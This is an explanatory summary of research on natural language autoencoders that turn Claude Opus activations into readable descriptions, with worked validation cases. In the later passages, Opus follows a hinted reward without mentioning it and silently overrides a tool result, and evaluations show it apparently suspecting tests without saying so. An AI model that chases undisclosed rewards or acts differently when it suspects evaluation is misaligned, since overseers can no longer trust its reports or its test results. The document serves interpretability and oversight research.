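A probe can only detect a property that somebody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a readout from Anthropic that needs no labels and produces ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

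$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They start out readable because both copies first learn from summaries that another model wrote. The old worry about powerful probes applies fully here, because the verbaliser is an entire language model and may infer things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore use other methods to check what the descriptions suggest.

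In one case, training data supported the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. In another case, a tool gave Opus the wrong result for a sum, 492, and Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this.

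The strongest checks are interventions. For a couplet that Opus would have ended with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description at the line break to refer to a mouse. They turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have promoted that word.

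A second experiment avoids this objection. The prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, although the edit did not include any number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

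Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested without saying so. A grader read descriptions from 50 random tokens per transcript and looked for any that referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such description, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never voiced a suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also had one, both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered Opus towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. They treat the rate as a relative measure, since 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

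Individual details in the descriptions are often false. For example, a description of a text on Korean history may name a source that the text never mentions. General themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, but the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check, and not for claims about the model's reasoning. The method also takes much more compute than a linear probe, which needs only one weighted sum. Describing each activation requires generating about 500 tokens, so the method can't be applied to every token of a large training run.
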